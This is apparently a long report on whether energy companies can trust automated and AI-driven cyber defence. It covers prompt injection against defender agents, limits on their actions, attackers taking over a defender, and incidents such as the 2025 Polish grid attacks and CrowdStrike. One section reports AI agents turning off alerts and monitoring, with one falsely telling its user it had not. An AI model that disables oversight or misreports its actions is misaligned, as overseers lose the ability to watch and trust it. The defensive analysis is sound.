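The guard also gives intruders a new way to hide, because the entries it blocks never reach the main model. Unless a person reviews blocked entries, an intruder could keep the agent from analysing evidence of a real attack by adding an obvious planted instruction to that evidence.

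### Limits on what an agent may do

Because no filter catches everything, Koutidis and colleagues also limit what a fooled model can do. The model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a program or disabling a user, and can't write commands itself. A separate program checks the details before turning the choice into a command.

In a test on a working installation, with three simulated attacks and 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Against password guessing, it proposed 36 blocks, all of the right address. Against an intruder running commands remotely, it proposed stopping one program but named the wrong target, which the checking program would have rejected. Against an intruder using a valid account, it proposed four blocks of the intruder's address but never proposed disabling the account, and an intruder with a valid password can log in from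 another address. Of the three attacks, this one is the closest to what happened in Ukraine in 2015.

Every action required manual approval and nobody approved any, so the trial did not show what the system would do to a network when acting alone. It also exposed a gap in the checks, because the program verifies that an address has the right format, but a correctly formatted address may belong to the control room. If planted text led the model to request a block on the SCADA server, that request could pass the checks.

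A protected list of equipment that the agent may never touch would close this gap, as long as a separate program enforces it. But intruders could then use the protected machines to avoid the agent. In Ukraine, they took over the operators' workstations, which any sensible company would put on such a list. The agent therefore needs to alert a person immediately when a protected machine looks compromised. None of these experiments measured how well a protected list works against an attacker who knows about it.

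Limiting actions per hour reduces the damage even when the deception succeeds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that wrongly disconnecting a substation costs 1 million. An attacker who fools the software about 30 substations causes 30 million in damage, or more if losing them together destabilises the grid. If the software may disconnect only two an hour and a person steps in within the hour, the loss is 2 million.

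An attacker could trick the software into using up its two disconnections on decoys before the real attack starts, which is another reason for the software to call a person when it reaches the limit. Mild actions, such as closing a remote session, need not count towards the limit. Koutidis and colleagues capped the number of actions per cycle and added a waiting period before the software acts on the same target again, but did not measure the effect of either. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* set limits on disruptive actions, though only in a simulated network.

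### Taking over the defender

Security software needs extensive access. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers, monitors their behaviour and can stop a program or isolate the machine. It usually has more power over a computer than the person using it. An agent that defends a whole network may need even more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their experimental defender administrative passwords, documentation of the network's layout and access to the monitoring systems, since real defenders know their own network. An intruder who took over such an agent would get all of this at once.

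An intruder can also use a defender's privileges without taking it over completely. In 2022, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach tested whether someone with an ordinary user account could trick security software into deleting the wrong files. Yair planted a file that the software would detect as malicious, then redirected the deletion to other files, including system files that the user had no right to delete. This worked on 6 of 11 products, and Microsoft, Trend Micro and Avast released fixes. The products had correctly detected a threat, so better detection would not have prevented the damage.

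Companies can reduce the harm an attacker can do through an agent by giving each agent only the access it needs. For instance, an agent that closes suspicious remote sessions does not need to change passwords or reach a protection relay. For AI that analyses plant data, CISA goes further and recommends that the OT network send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access back in. Someone who took over the AI could then read or falsify its analysis but could not use it to send commands. However, the AI could not isolate anything inside the plant either, so a company that follows this advice gives up most of the speed expected from autonomous response there.

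The evidence on narrow privileges comes mainly from other settings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system for cloud engineering that limits an agent's permissions and retries. Every test run ended in either a verified result or a recorded failure. This suggests that a restricted agent can fail in an orderly way, but the tests did not examine whether an intruder could break the restrictions.

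### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance during a theft of $6.3 billion. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the passwords, but the intruders had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to get malware onto another engineer's computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and the AI tool to take over two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises payments, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

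Experts disagree about how much AI mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance published its report, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that a wave of AI hacking was coming. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considered the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software were all familiar, and "none of it required a model".

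Segal's reading fits the published timeline better. The intruders had been at work for more than four months before they used the AI tool, and they needed another nine days afterwards. The timeline doesn't show how much time the tool saved them or whether they could have reached the two developers without it. Both accounts describe the tool only as an internal AI tool, so it may have had no defensive role.

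For an energy company, the main lesson of the case is that an attacker can take control of an agent through the computers staff use to manage it. If an analyst can tell a defensive agent to isolate a substation, an intruder on the analyst's laptop can do the same, and the command will appear to come from a legitimate user. Narrow privileges limit what the intruder can order, and the company can require a second person to confirm drastic actions from a separate device. Binance's experience in June also suggests that containing one infected machine, however quickly, may not end an intrusion.

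### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An agent can also disable a safeguard without being attacked. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed its monitoring to match an example it was following. The agent then told the user that it had not done so.

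OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". In both cases, the agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. These cases show that the failure happens, but its frequency is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks such agents completed without a problem.

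These agents were writing and repairing software under conditions very different from a control room, but the ambiguity in their instructions is ordinary enough that it could occur there too. A shift supervisor might tell an agent not to send notifications about a substation during maintenance, and the agent might also suppress alarms about intruders, or keep them off after the work ends. Filters against text planted by attackers wouldn't help, because the instruction would really come from the supervisor.

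A company can make this failure less likely by denying the agent the privileges it would need to switch off the monitoring. CISA advises recording an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which would at least show who or what changed a setting. A separate system should also raise an alarm when the monitoring stops reporting, since the second OpenAI case shows that an agent's account of its actions can be false.

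## What automatic defences have stopped in practice

The best public evidence of an automatic defence stopping a real attack on an energy company comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy computers and controllers at a large combined heat and power plant, at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a smaller heat and power plant. Two reports by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident response teams, describe the attacks. *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers the large plant and the farms. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the attack on the smaller plant, which took investigators more than three months to understand.

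### Decoy files at the large plant

The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. On the morning of the attack, the attackers logged in through its VPN and reached a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and settings for an organisation's Windows computers. Administrators normally use group policies on this server to send settings to every machine, but the attackers used one to run a data wiper called DynoWiper on the plant's computers. DynoWiper overwrites the beginning of each file and up to 4,096 other places in it with random data, then deletes the file. Overwriting only parts of a large file is faster and still makes it unrecoverable.

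The plant's antivirus software did not recognise DynoWiper. ESET, which made the plant's EDR software, suspects that the attack was by Sandworm, the Russian group it blames for the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine. Sandworm rarely reuses a destructive program that security products already detect, so a defence that looks for known files will usually miss the group's latest program.

The EDR software stopped the wiper with decoys known as canary files. Nobody has any reason to change these files, so the software blocks any program that starts to. DynoWiper alters nearly every file it finds outside a short list of system folders, so it soon reached the decoys. By then it was running on more than 100 machines, and the EDR software halted the overwriting on all of them.

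Elastic Security Labs' *DYNOWIPER* describes a test of the same wiper against Elastic's own product, which also uses canary files. According to Elastic, the product blocked the wiper before it could cause damage. A plant can't count on the same result, because the wiper destroys whatever it reaches before the first canary file.

Canary files suit automatic action unusually well. Harmless programs almost never write to them, though a badly configured backup tool might, so few alarms are false. A mistake usually does little harm, since the software stops one program and leaves the computer running. Waiting for an analyst would have allowed serious damage, because nobody could have stopped the wiper on 100 machines in time. The trigger also needs no AI, only a rule that an engineer could explain to a plant manager in one sentence.

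The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly modified wiper, and failed again. CERT Polska describes one further attempt, while ESET counts two and thinks both probably failed. The new files carry build times of 14:17 and 15:10 Polish time, which are easy to forge but fit the rest of the evidence. If the times are right, the attackers could still distribute programs across the network hours after their first login that day. The EDR software had given the plant more time, but somebody still had to remove the attackers.

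The attackers also used a remote console to start a server from a tiny version of Linux instead of its usual operating system. They then overwrote parts of its disks and tried to reconfigure the disk arrays. EDR software runs inside the usual operating system, so it could not have protected a server started this way.

### How much was at stake

Officials disagree about how close the campaign came to cutting off power. *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, a July 2026 UK government statement that blames Russia's security service, the FSB, says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The Record quotes a senior minister saying the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout. But Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reports Prime Minister Donald Tusk's assurance that the system was never at risk.

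CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk, at least about the farms, since the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped generating. The British figure is close to the number of the large plant's heat customers, and the statement does not explain how so many people would have lost electricity.

The EDR software clearly saved data at the large plant, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it also kept people's heating on. ESET found nothing in DynoWiper aimed at industrial equipment. Without the software, though, the plant would probably have lost many of its workstations and might have had to run its boilers without them in freezing weather.

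### Months of earlier warnings

The plant had signs of an intrusion long before December. Between March and May 2025, someone reached the domain controller and began exploring the network, mostly during office hours. The intruder took screenshots of individual machines and looked through the files of others, most of which had "scada" in their names. Nearly a month after the intruder reached the domain controller, the EDR software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. Shortly afterwards, the intruder forged a login ticket, then copied the organisation's entire account database in the second half of July.

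More signs followed late in the year. The attackers repeatedly logged in to the VPN with accounts that did not require a second proof of identity. The EDR software recorded traces of a common hacking toolkit, and the antivirus software quarantined a copy of memory that could contain passwords. The attackers also added a firewall rule that allowed all traffic to one device and switched off logging for that traffic.

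CERT Polska could not confirm that the spring intruder and the December attackers were the same. Either way, someone had copied the plant's account database five months before the wiper ran. A thorough password reset and two-factor authentication on the VPN might have kept the December attackers out, and the plant had ample time for both. The report does not describe how the plant responded to the EDR alert.

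Automation could have helped here too, but to a lesser extent. Software could have disabled the account involved in the password theft within seconds, interrupting one administrator's work. Removing an intruder who can forge login tickets requires a much wider reset, which could interrupt the plant's own services. Few companies would leave that to software. ESET warns that defending a network becomes extremely difficult once an intruder has full administrative rights. Such an intruder can often switch off security software as well, so the plant may have been fortunate that its EDR software was still running in December.

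### Default passwords at the wind and solar farms

Each affected farm connects to the grid through an unstaffed substation that its owners and the grid operator manage remotely. Each substation had a combined firewall and VPN device that was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have opened several farms. Once inside, the attackers went through the equipment.

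| Equipment | Way in | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units | Default account | Loaded corrupt firmware, which made the units restart endlessly |
| Mikronika remote terminal units | Default password with full rights | Ran a command to delete all files |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default file-transfer account | Deleted essential files, so the relays shut down and could not restart |
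| Operator computers | Default administrator password | Ran DynoWiper |
| Moxa converters, which link older equipment to the network | Default password | Reset the devices, then changed their passwords and network addresses to slow the repair |

Without the remote terminal units, the grid operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity.

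Changing a password would have prevented some of this damage. Where an operator computer had a different administrator password, the attackers tried and failed to break it and left the computer undamaged. The sabotage was partly automated and worked through the devices in order of network address. When it failed on one device, it did not continue to later addresses in that part of the network, so one well-protected device may have spared others.

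Other protective settings were off or incomplete. The newer Hitachi units could check that firmware was genuine, but nobody had enabled the check, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it anyway. Dragos points out that small energy sites often have tight budgets and fall below the size at which security rules apply. Many also share a standard configuration, so an attack that works at one site can work at others.

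The closest comparison with the large plant is the operator computers at the farms. They ran the same program as the first DynoWiper attempt at the plant, apart from a file path left in the code. EDR software stopped the program at the plant, but it did its damage on the farm computers, where CERT Polska mentions no EDR software. The plant and the farms also differed in staffing, budgets and equipment, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it makes it less likely that the wiper failed at the plant because of its own fault.

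Defenders also had time to act at the farms. On 8 December, the attackers changed settings on some operator computers and added a firewall rule disguised as a Microsoft update. On 25 December, they scanned the network and tried to log in at every site with Mikronika units. Software that closed their VPN sessions that day would have acted four days before the sabotage. A person who saw the same activity could have done the same, but people may not think to check unstaffed substations over Christmas.

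The attack also suggests roughly how much harm wrongly isolating a wind farm would do. The grid operator lost contact with at least 30 farms, but generation continued. If defensive software mistakenly cut one farm's data link, the immediate harm would presumably be smaller, and staff could restore the link without replacing a controller. The harm would be greater if the grid operator urgently needed that farm to reduce its output.

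### The smaller plant's stopped turbine

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. A misconfiguration allowed devices on this network to connect to one another. The attackers began scanning the network on 18 December, found an industrial controller at the plant with a default password, and used the controller as a gateway to the control network.

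The attackers explored the plant for a week. On 21 December, they scanned one part of the network, starting with the address of the SCADA system, and on 25 December they connected to three Siemens controllers. On 29 December, they were active from about 5:30 a.m. The controllers went into stop mode, and the attackers set passwords to prevent staff from restarting or reprogramming them. At about 7:00, the steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down.

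The staff first suspected an error by contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. At about 7:30, the staff began recovery by resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of their programs. Customers kept their heat and electricity. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could presumably have interfered again.

The staff misjudged the cause but still recovered quickly, because reloading the programs was the right repair in either case. However, their mistake left the attackers' connection open, and resetting the controllers erased logs that investigators later needed. The plant reported the event for information only, but CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks.

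CERT Polska mentions no automatic defence acting at this plant. On the 29th, software would have had much the same difficulty as the staff in recognising an attack, since engineers also stop controllers during maintenance. The scan eight days earlier was a clearer signal, because a controller that normally exchanges data with the grid operator does not need to search the plant's network for SCADA equipment. Blocking that controller's access to the rest of the plant would probably have interrupted some of the grid operator's readings without stopping the turbine.

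A firewall with a short list of permitted connections could have done this without detecting anything, because it automatically blocks every connection that isn't on the list. CERT Polska recommends such lists for links to private mobile networks, along with monitoring for unusual traffic. A list takes little work to run, though engineers have to update it whenever they add a legitimate connection.

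### Filtering traffic floods

Automatic defence is far more routine against traffic floods, which send a website or network more data than it can handle. Cloudflare (2026), whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, says it stopped 18.2 million floods at the network level in the third quarter of 2026 without human intervention. That is more than 8,000 an hour, and 96% of the floods ended in under ten minutes.

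No company could ask an analyst to approve each response at that rate. Most floods would be over before the analyst had read the alert. Some last much longer, though. The longest from one family of hijacked devices that quarter lasted almost 50 hours, which leaves plenty of time for people to adjust the filters.

Some floods are also easy to tell from real traffic. In one common method, the attacker sends small queries to public internet directory servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. A filter can discard replies to queries that the victim never sent. Floods of ordinary web requests are harder to identify because each request can look like a visit from a customer.

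Cloudflare doesn't report how much legitimate traffic its filters wrongly blocked. This matters for an electricity company because thousands of customers may open its outage map at once during a storm, and a filter could mistake them for an attack. Still, a customer who can't load the map is much better off than one whose substation has been disconnected, and staff can relax a filter quickly. Automatic filtering is therefore worth using even if it makes a fair number of mistakes, as long as the traffic that controls equipment travels on a separate network.

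The number of attacks is also a poor measure of the harm that filtering prevents. About 98% of the floods stayed below one gigabit per second. A flood of that size is enough to overwhelm a server or website, according to Cloudflare, but a well-equipped network might absorb it. Without filtering, some floods would have taken a service offline for a few minutes and others would have gone unnoticed.

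### Containing computers and accounts

Security products also isolate office computers and accounts automatically. Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its Defender software isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. The published timeline breaks down those 128 seconds.

| Event | Time | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| A user opened a malicious file | Between 8:30 and 9:22 | – |
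| Defender raised its first alerts | 9:23:20 | About 1 to 53 minutes |
| Defender chose to isolate the computer | 9:25:02 | 102 seconds |
| The isolation procedure started | 9:25:16 | 14 seconds |
| The computer was off the network | 9:25:28 | 12 seconds |

If the user opened the file at 8:30, detection took about 53 of the 55 minutes. An intruder who took the average 29 minutes to reach another machine would have got there before being detected. Microsoft found no attempt to reach another machine in this case.

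Defender took most of the 128 seconds to decide, because it compares several signals before it acts. That is quick enough for most criminal intrusions but too slow for a self-spreading wiper such as NotPetya. Canary files can allow a faster response because the security software on a computer can identify a program that touches one of these decoys and needs no other evidence.

Microsoft chose to publicise this incident, and a company selling a product will pick one that went well. The contents page of its annual security report, Microsoft (2025), lists a ransomware attack "stopped in under two minutes". Neither example shows how long Defender usually takes.

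Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its automatic containment at 99% or higher, based on real use. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, or p in the threshold rule. If that figure is right, acting at once is justified unless a wrong action does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. The harm from wrongly isolating an ordinary office laptop is well below that limit.

The 99% figure does not show how many attacks Defender misses. Software that acted only on the most obvious intrusions could reach 99% while missing most of the rest. Microsoft also judges for itself which of Defender's actions were correct, using machine learning and expert review. Without the total number of actions, outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining 1% represents ten wrongly isolated computers or ten thousand.

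Microsoft's average across many customers may also not apply to an individual power company, because precision (the share of alarms that are correct) depends on how common attacks are. For a company with the same rate of false alarms but a hundredth as many attacks, precision would fall to roughly 50%. The actual difference in attack rates is unknown, so a plant would need to measure its own error rate before relying on Microsoft's.

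A correct automatic action can also cause trouble if staff don't realise the system took it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise Defender had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the organisation's security leadership. Microsoft would presumably count this as a success, since Defender contained a real threat.

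Microsoft advises customers to keep automatic containment on, arguing that even a few extra minutes can give an attacker time to do serious damage. Staff can reverse any action, and isolation ends automatically after a set time. The time limit reduces the harm from a mistake, but someone has to investigate a real infection before the computer reconnects.

### What these tools may do in a plant

Microsoft Defender's automatic isolation covers only end-user workstations and was still in preview in May 2026, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) explains that on servers a whole network depends on, Defender blocks only the functions an attacker is using, because full isolation could disrupt the business. A SCADA server calls for at least the same caution.

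Customers can also exclude computers, accounts or addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft recommends against this because it weakens protection, but an energy company has good reason to do it for the machines its dispatchers depend on. Many energy companies also separate their office and control networks for safety. ESET considers this legitimate, but says it usually reduces what defenders can see and can slow their response.

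Some OT products can act without approval. Darktrace's can if the customer allows it, but the vendors' figures above do not show how many plants permit this or how often the software then makes a mistake. Most industrial controllers and remote terminal units cannot run EDR software at all. At the Polish farms and the smaller plant, protection for these devices had to come from passwords, firewalls and the devices' own settings.

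Automatic action is more promising on control-room computers, because many run Windows. The operator computers at the Polish farms ran Windows 10, and DynoWiper overwrote their files. Canary files would suit control-room computers better than isolation, because stopping one destructive program leaves the operator's display connected. A false alarm would most likely stop a backup or maintenance tool, though engineers should test that on a spare machine first.

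## Defensive actions that caused the outage

Protective systems have also stopped energy equipment that no attacker had touched. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia had a 48-hour emergency shutdown because an engineer had installed a software update on one office computer. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), published in the Washington Post, draws on a report to the US nuclear regulator and on comments from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology.

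### Missing readings at the Hatch plant

The office computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to keep the data on both systems the same. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too. The missing values registered as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel, and the plant's safety systems shut the reactor down.

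A company spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips, said the safety systems had worked as designed and the plant was never in danger. Both statements are plausible. When a water reading disappears, a safety system can't distinguish a dead data link from an empty reservoir, and nuclear fuel without cooling can melt within hours, so engineers design the system to treat a missing reading as the worst case. A system that ignored missing readings would have kept Hatch running that day, but it would also keep a reactor running during a real leak that had knocked out the sensor.

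People could have prevented this shutdown beforehand, but could hardly have stopped it once it began. Technicians knew that certain computers on the office and control networks communicated in both directions. According to Phillips, they had found this while looking for security weaknesses and had not yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that it synchronised the two systems, or that restarting one would reset the other. Once the readings had disappeared, asking an operator to approve the shutdown would have achieved little, since an operator who can't see the water level ought to approve it. Afterwards, the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the servers involved.

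Security software could cause the same kind of shutdown by isolating a server that passes readings to a safety system. The safety system might trip the plant seconds later, even though isolating a server looks much milder than tripping a generator. Before engineers let software isolate a machine, they need to know which other systems read its data and how those systems behave when the data stops.

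Security testing has also interrupted supply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to industrial control security describes a natural gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that led to the SCADA system and locked up that system, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

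### Genuine files and links that security software blocked

Antivirus software has a long history of disabling the computers it protects. In April 2010, a McAfee update made its antivirus software quarantine a file that Windows XP needs to run, and the affected computers restarted repeatedly. The recent cases are milder, but they involve a product that many energy companies use in their offices.

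On 30 April 2026, Microsoft updated the signatures that Defender uses to recognise malware. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender then flagged genuine root certificates as a trojan, and that some administrators found it had removed them. Windows uses root certificates to check that a website or program comes from its stated source. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's government response team, identifies two affected certificates and warns that the error could disrupt encrypted connections and checks on signed software. At an energy company, this could cause a supplier's remote connection to fail or a computer to reject a legitimate update, but it would be unlikely to stop a pump.

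The mistake apparently began with a real attack. A volunteer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Learn (2026), quotes a press account saying that Microsoft was rushing to block malware signed with compromised certificates. The new detection logic flagged both these and the genuine root certificates. Microsoft had corrected the error by 4 May, but in the meantime, as Underhill notes, IT teams had to work out whether they were looking at an intrusion or a broken detection. Investigating this could easily take longer than restoring the certificates.

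Four months later, Defender blocked links to Google searches in emails and Teams messages. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the fault lasted about seven and a half hours on 2 September and the links also failed in ordinary browsers. Microsoft blamed "inaccurate" behaviour in its threat detection and classed the event as an advisory, which suggests a fairly limited problem. Users could still type in their searches.

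Anyone would have recognised a Google search as harmless, but nobody could review every link in every office. Microsoft could instead have tested each new detection against a list of sites and files that its software should never block. The same approach would suit a control room, where the list of essential programs is far shorter and changes less often.

### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

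The largest outage that security software has caused came from a faulty update, not a false alarm. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file to help its Falcon EDR software recognise attacks. The file called for 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Many of the computers crashed again at every restart until someone started them in recovery mode and deleted the file.

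Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected 8.5 million devices. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, so it reached an average of about 109,000 of these devices a minute. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, where one cause makes many devices fail in the same way at once. Security software is especially prone to it because vendors want protection against a new attack to reach every customer quickly.

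Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to the company's service was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete after ten days. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists disruption to aviation, emergency services, finance, healthcare and retail, though a separate failure of Microsoft's cloud service the day before contributed to the disruption.

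Electricity supply was almost entirely unaffected. Six American regional grid operators told Public Power Current or announced publicly that day that the grid was running normally. Only one of them, ISO New England, mentioned failures of its own, in some internal systems that staff had already restored. Tom Alrich, a consultant on the North American grid's security rules, said in Energy Central's *Did NERC CIP compliance protect utilities from the CrowdStrike update?* that he had heard of no utility with trouble in its operational systems. He might not have heard of every failed workstation, but a large failure in a control room would have been hard to keep quiet.

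Alrich credits the habit of not installing updates automatically. The rules require operators of the more important grid control systems to have a process for testing new malware signatures before installing them. Alrich doubts that any utility had even begun its tests before the news broke, so the delay alone would have protected them. But delaying updates also leaves computers unprotected against new attacks. That may not be worth the risk for an office laptop, since intruders sometimes exploit a new flaw within a day, but it makes more sense for a control-room computer behind several firewalls, because attacks on the grid have usually taken months to prepare.

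Alrich adds that a failure in one control centre would probably not have cut anyone's power, because utilities keep redundant backups and practise switching to them every year. These backups help if a fire destroys the main control centre, but they offer less protection if both centres run the same security software and install the same update in the same hour.

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by releasing its faulty update in stages. If it had sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have had a clear reason to stop. An energy company can take the same precaution by trying a new playbook or retrained model at one substation first.

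### The pipeline that people stopped

A human supervisor, not software, ordered the most disruptive precautionary shutdown in the energy industry. It stopped Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Blount (2021), the company's president, told a committee of Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* that an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began closing the lines at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

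The supervisor wanted to keep the malware out of the control network, if it had not already got in. Nobody knew yet where the attack had started or how far it had spread. Every employee at Colonial has the authority to stop work if they think the safety of the company's systems is at risk.

With help from Mandiant, the company returned some local lines to manual operation within hours, but it did not begin restarting all its pipelines until the evening of 12 May. The system moves more than 100 million gallons on a busy day, so the five-and-a-half-day outage could have held up more than 500 million. Drivers began panic buying, and some filling stations ran out of fuel.

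Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", as one would expect from the head of a company under questioning a month after the event, with the investigation unfinished. He said the encryption was in the office systems and did not describe any malware in the control network. CNN reported at the time, citing people briefed on the matter, that the attack had also hit the billing system and that the company worried about how to charge its customers. If so, the stoppage lasted so long partly for commercial reasons.

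The decision still looks defensible given what the supervisor knew at 5:00. Suppose that, if the malware was on its way to the controls, waiting a few hours for better information would have led to damage ten times as costly as the stoppage. The threshold rule then justified stopping at once if the chance that the malware was on its way there was more than about 9%. A reasonable person with no idea where the intruders were could have put the chance higher than that. If the damage would only have equalled the cost of the stoppage, the chance had to exceed 50%, and the decision looks much weaker.

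Colonial could have responded more narrowly by cutting the links between its office and control networks and continuing to pump. But any malware already on the control network would have remained there, and the company would have needed enough people who could run the line without its computers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that Blount admitted many of the older workers with this skill had been retiring. Executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting with computerised controls would be faster.

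Automation would have done little to reduce the disruption. Software with a rule to stop the pipeline whenever ransomware appeared on the office network could have acted about an hour earlier that morning, but fuel deliveries would still have been interrupted for days. In the Swedish experiment, people used shutdowns far more sparingly than the programs did, but at Colonial, people who could not see the extent of the attack chose the broadest response available.

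### The shutdowns that exposed Triton

Shutting a plant down can be the right response even when nothing is wrong with the physical process. Refineries and chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to attack this system at a large refinery and petrochemical complex in the Middle East.

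Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* reports that intruders got malware onto the workstation that engineers used to program a plant's safety controllers. Someone had left the system in program mode, which allows changes to the controllers' instructions. When the malware tried to reprogram a controller, the controller detected an anomaly and shut the plant down. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage.

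In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, experts from Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, and from the consultancy ARC say that human errors made the attack of 4 August possible and that the controller shut the plant down as designed. Schneider has an interest in this account, but the second claim seems right. The pressure and temperature may have been normal, but operators could no longer rely on the controllers to act if that changed, and running a refinery in that condition could kill people.

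The August shutdown was the second. Wikipedia's *Triton (malware)* says that the intruders had already set off the safety system in June, and that people at the time blamed the brief shutdown on a mechanical problem. Only the August shutdown led to the investigation that found the malware. The June shutdown therefore did the plant no good, because it restarted with the intruders still inside. A person could have prevented both shutdowns by taking the safety system out of program mode, and could probably have prevented the second by treating the first as a possible attack.

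After an automatic shutdown, people have to restart the equipment, and they need to know why it stopped to do that safely. In 2025, staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant wrongly blamed contractors for their stopped turbine. If defensive software disconnects or stops something, it should at least record why it did so somewhere that a reset will not erase.

### Which of these failures need AI

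The table groups the false or excessive stops by mechanism. It lists the certificate error under breadth of response because Microsoft was reacting to a real threat, although an automatic update also spread the error. It omits Triton because the controller was right to stop.

| Mechanism | Cases | What could have prevented it | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless activity misread | Google links, 2026; McAfee, 2010 | Tests against files and sites that the software must never block | Alarms about rare but legitimate work, such as restoring supply after a storm |
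| Missing data read as danger | Hatch, 2008 | Removing the link between the office and control computers | A model that treats a silent sensor as a sign of an intruder |
| Faulty update reaching every machine | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Release in stages; testing by customers | A retrained model that makes worse decisions everywhere without crashing |
| Correct detection, too broad a response | DigiCert certificates, 2026; Colonial, 2021 | A narrower detection rule; the ability to keep pumping with the office cut off | An agent that chooses the broad response itself |

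All of these failures could happen without AI. Hatch's safety system needed only a limit on the water level, CrowdStrike's crash came from an ordinary programming error, and a person stopped the pipeline. Machine learning may have contributed to the Google case, but a badly written rule could have produced the same result. An energy company that uses playbooks instead of AI is still exposed to all four mechanisms.

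AI seems most likely to make the last one more common. In Barnes's test, language models often acted against harmless machines or accounts as well as the real threat. Engineers can read a playbook to find its broadest possible response, but they cannot tell from an agent's code which action it will choose, so they have to limit its actions in advance.

People who write update procedures also worry too little about a model that gets worse without any obvious failure. Operators notice crashed computers within minutes, but if a retrained model began to isolate legitimate maintenance sessions slightly more often at 200 substations, each site might blame its own contractors for weeks. Comparing the number of automatic actions across all sites before and after each update would reveal the change sooner.

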